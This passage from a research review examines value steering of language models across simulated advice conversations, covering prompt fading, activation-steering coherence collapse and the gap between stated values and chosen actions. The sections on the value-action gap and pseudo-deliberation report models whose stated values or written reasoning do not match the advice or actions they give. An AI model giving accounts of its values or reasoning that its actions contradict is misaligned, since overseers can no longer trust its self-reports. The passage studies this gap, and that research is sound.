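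Factors other than the prompt wearing off contributed to this fall. The user began pushing for security in the second message, which is when the drop occurred. Even without steering, Qwen starts high and declines, with a net drift of −0.87 when the user takes no side and −1.18 when the user pushes for security. That leaves a drop of about 0.8 to explain. In the same condition, Llama-70B declined gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

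### Which side prevails

When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant usually followed. Adding steering in the same direction made little further difference for Qwen and Llama-8B, though prompts had some further effect on Llama-70B.

Steering and the user pushed for opposing values in 48 cases (three models, two value conflicts, four methods and two directions). In 39 of them, the average effect favoured the value the model already preferred, regardless of whether steering or the user was pushing for it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which of the two prevails.

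A simpler reading is that the two pushes roughly cancel out. The count also depends on the meaning of zero, which is the average score for the training texts and may not correspond to an answer that treats both values equally. In two printed conversations about the career change, Llama-70B's first answer weighs both options without choosing, but one scores 0.02 and the other 0.87. The difference in scores between two conditions is therefore safer evidence than whether a score is above zero.

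### Fading prompts and breaking text

The clearest test of whether steering fades comes from conversations in which both the steering and the user pushed the model towards the value it favours less. Nobody argued for the value it prefers, so opposition can't explain a return to that value. In the table, the first number is the net drift, which is positive when the answers moved back towards the preferred value. The second is coherence, which another model scored from 0 to 100. Without steering or a push from the user, coherence was about 84 for Qwen and 93 for the Llama models.

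| Model and target value | System prompt | Adaptive prompt | CAA | Soft CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, power | 0.41 / 83 | 0.13 / 78 | −0.98 / 61 | −0.05 / 79 |
| Llama-8B, power | 1.15 / 93 | 0.18 / 93 | −0.13 / 85 | −0.11 / 93 |
| Llama-70B, power | 0.94 / 93 | 0.56 / 93 | −0.44 / 92 | −0.12 / 93 |
| Qwen, security | −0.09 / 79 | −0.39 / 81 | −0.06 / 25 | −0.86 / 46 |
| Llama-8B, security | 1.25 / 93 | 1.04 / 93 | −0.48 / 29 | −0.37 / 74 |
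| Llama-70B, security | 0.89 / 93 | 0.92 / 93 | −0.14 / 79 | −0.14 / 84 |

With a system prompt, Llama-8B moved towards power for the first three or four turns, then reversed and favoured universalism by the seventh, even though the prompt and the user both still favoured power. The text stayed fluent throughout, so its quality would not have alerted a developer. Reminders helped a good deal when the target was power but hardly at all when it was security.

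CAA and soft CAA drifted back less, but they could make the model repeat itself badly. In one printed conversation, CAA steers Llama-70B towards security while the user longs for independence. The fifth answer starts with a warning that the risks are real, then repeats "lack of" over and over. When CAA steered Qwen towards security and the user agreed, 74% of its sentences closely repeated earlier ones, compared with 9% without steering.

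The probe's scores mean little for such text. It gave the "lack of" answer +0.87, which counts as favouring self-direction and is the same score it gave the readable first answer. Liscio and colleagues attribute CAA's steady scores in collapsed conversations to the repetition. The best evidence for activation steering therefore comes from the rows where the text stayed coherent. On both Llama models, soft CAA steered towards power with no loss of coherence, and the last answer scored slightly closer to power than the first. However, Llama-8B's answers drifted part of the way back after the first three or four turns, without a lasting switch to universalism.

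Steering towards security damaged the text in all three models. In the other conflict, between power and universalism, CAA damaged Qwen's text when it steered towards power. It damaged the Llama models' text when it steered towards universalism, which those models already favour, so the damage can't be caused only by steering against a model's bias.

Stronger steering can also make the text incoherent. When CAA steered Llama-8B towards security with the user's support, coherence was 90 at a strength of 3, 29 at 4 and 12 at 5. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 barely changed the average effect. Liscio and colleagues used one strength per model for both directions, and tuning each direction separately might avoid some of the collapses in coherence.

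### Limits of the simulated conversations

Nobody has checked the probe against human judgements of these conversations. It was trained on separate short texts, but here it reads an activation that reflects the whole conversation, including the user's messages. If the user keeps mentioning pensions and health insurance, the score for security might rise even when the assistant's advice stays the same. This could account for some of the user's apparent influence.

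The comparison may also favour activation steering, because the steering vectors and the probe come from the same labelled texts. A vector could raise the probe's score by making answers resemble those texts in ways that have little to do with the value. Running the conversation again without steering removes the vector's direct effect on the probe, but not any effect of this resemblance.

The users were also simulated. Gemma played all of them, and its messages kept arguing for the value it was instructed to promote. Real people change the subject, bring up new facts or change their minds, and some are more persuasive than Gemma.

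Some models also seem to yield to pressure more than others. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a second copy of each of four unsteered models argued against the first copy's choices for nine rounds. The models tended towards extremes, and some kept their choices throughout. Results from three assistants may therefore be a poor guide to how other models behave.

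### Stated values and chosen actions

Advice could express a value for ten turns and still lead to a decision that goes against it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared what models say about a value with the action they choose, but did not steer the models.

The dataset covers 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. For each setting and each of 56 narrow Schwartz values, it includes one generated action that expresses the value and another that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of the actions correct.

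Each model first stated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting, then chose between the two actions in a separate task. The researchers worded each task in eight ways and averaged the results. In one mismatch, a model disagreed with social power as a value in an Indian workplace but chose to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines.

Across seven models, stated values and actions disagreed in 14% to 19% of 7,392 comparisons. If about a quarter of the answers in each task reject the value and the two tasks are unrelated, 37.5% of the pairs would disagree by chance ($2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$). A model's stated values therefore help predict its actions, but fall far short of guaranteeing them.

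The paper's main measure makes the gap between what models say and what they choose look larger and more variable. It is an F1 score that treats rejecting a value as the result to detect, so cases where the model accepts the value in both its statement and its action don't count towards the score. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.18, although their mismatch rates were 15% and 19%. GPT-3.5 seldom chose an action against a value, even when it had said it disagreed with that value. When Claude Sonnet 4's statement and action didn't match, it had usually accepted the value and then chosen the action against it.

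Some mismatches may come from the actions the models were given. Delegating work and setting deadlines are ordinary parts of management, and a person who dislikes social power could still do both. The models also had to pick one of two ready-made actions and couldn't propose a compromise. One of the researchers checked 7,106 mismatches for potential harm and identified a risk in 480, mostly discrimination.

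Random variation could explain other mismatches between a model's questionnaire answers and its actions. Du and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item of the 40-item PVQ, but never when it had to choose between two actions. Mistral-7B didn't change any of its PVQ answers. GLM4-9B probably varied more on the questionnaire partly because each item has six options instead of two. Still, a questionnaire given only once can be a poor record of a model's values.

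*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Siqi Shen, 2025) also found only weak correlations between models' measured values and the actions they prefer, however those values were measured.

### Pseudo-deliberation

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that reasoning about values before answering often widened the gap slightly rather than closing it. They use "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that appeals to values the answer doesn't reflect.

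The study used 4,941 requests for advice, many of them existing dilemmas rewritten by GPT-4o. For each request, a model first stated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote its advice once immediately (fast) and once after four steps of written reasoning (slow). Two GPT-4.1 models identified the values in the advice, and their agreement with human labels had a kappa of about 0.62.

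The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on 500 requests, measured by macro F1 over three labels (encourage, neutral and discourage). Random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

The gap between stated values and advice is much larger than the effect of reasoning on it. After reasoning, GPT-4o's match with its stated values drops by 0.038 here, 0.029 on the full set of requests and 0.019 in the paper's test of repairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gemini, the newest of the four models, matched its stated values better after reasoning, so the harm from reasoning may not extend to current models.

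The gap between the values a model endorses and those its advice supports is partly a result of how Rakshit and colleagues asked about values. The model rates each value separately, so it can rate both self-direction and security as values it would encourage. Its advice about a job offer then has to favour one of them, or may not mention the other. Rakshit and colleagues count an unmentioned value as neutral, so leaving out an endorsed value is a mismatch.

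GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It kept security and universalism more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training teaches models to prefer safe, socially acceptable answers. But someone who considers excitement and decides against it has deliberated properly, so leaving a value out of the advice isn't always a failure.

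### Rewriting the answer

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to steer GPT-4o's advice to match the model's own stated values. One method detects mismatches in the finished advice, plans corrections and rewrites the text. Another does the same to the reasoning and then generates new advice. A third revises the reasoning first and rewrites the advice if it still doesn't match.

| Version | Match with stated values (F1) | Preferred by people |
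|---|---|---|
| Fast advice, unchanged | 0.451 | |
| Advice rewritten once | 0.539 | 68% |
| Advice rewritten up to twice | 0.577 | 65% |
| Slow advice, unchanged | 0.432 | |
| Reasoning revised once | 0.431 | 57% |
| Reasoning revised up to twice | 0.444 | 60% |
| Reasoning revised once, then advice if needed | 0.533 | 72% |

For the last column, people saw the stated values and chose whether the changed or the original answer fitted those values better. The percentages leave out ties. Each version was compared with its own starting point, fast or slow.

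Rewriting the advice clearly worked better than revising only the reasoning, because advice written from the revised reasoning could drop the values again. But the automatic scores are biased towards rewriting, because the system uses the same value detector to guide corrections and score the results, and accepts a rewrite only if its score doesn't fall. Allowing a second rewrite raised the automatic score from 0.539 to 0.577, but people didn't prefer the result more often. Some of that gain may therefore appear only in the detector's scores.

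A developer could use the same procedure with a user's value profile as the target. The results are also a reason to check a steered model's final answer, since its reasoning may refer to the target value repeatedly and still lead to advice that ignores it.

### What a gap implies about steering

Steering can change a model's decisions even if a gap remains between its words and actions. Suppose a model rates security 5 out of 6 on a questionnaire but chooses the secure option only 40% of the time. If steering raises these figures to 6 and 60%, it has changed the model's decisions. If the rating rises to 6 but the choices stay at 40%, steering has changed only the questionnaire answers. Measurements of unsteered models can't distinguish these outcomes, but they do show that a higher questionnaire score is weak evidence of different decisions.

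A direct test has to change a model's values and then measure both its statements and its choices. The survey training by Nie and colleagues came close to such a test. It changed some verdicts and game choices but not others.

The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) used prompts to steer three models with one to three billion parameters. Each prompt gave high or low priority to each of six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, which produced 64 profiles. The models then stated their agreement with Schwartz's narrow values and chose actions in 616 scenarios. Their actions contradicted their stated values less often than without steering under 13 of the 64 profiles for Llama, 16 for Gemma and 45 for Qwen. Qwen had the most room to improve, since it contradicted itself in 480 scenarios without a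 profile. Fewer contradictions mean that words and actions agree more often, but both could still depart from the profile in the prompt.

Lekkerkerker also describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues trained models' statements and actions separately. Training one had poor and unpredictable effects on the other. If this holds for Schwartz's values, a developer who wants a model to decide differently will need to train it on decisions as well as on statements.
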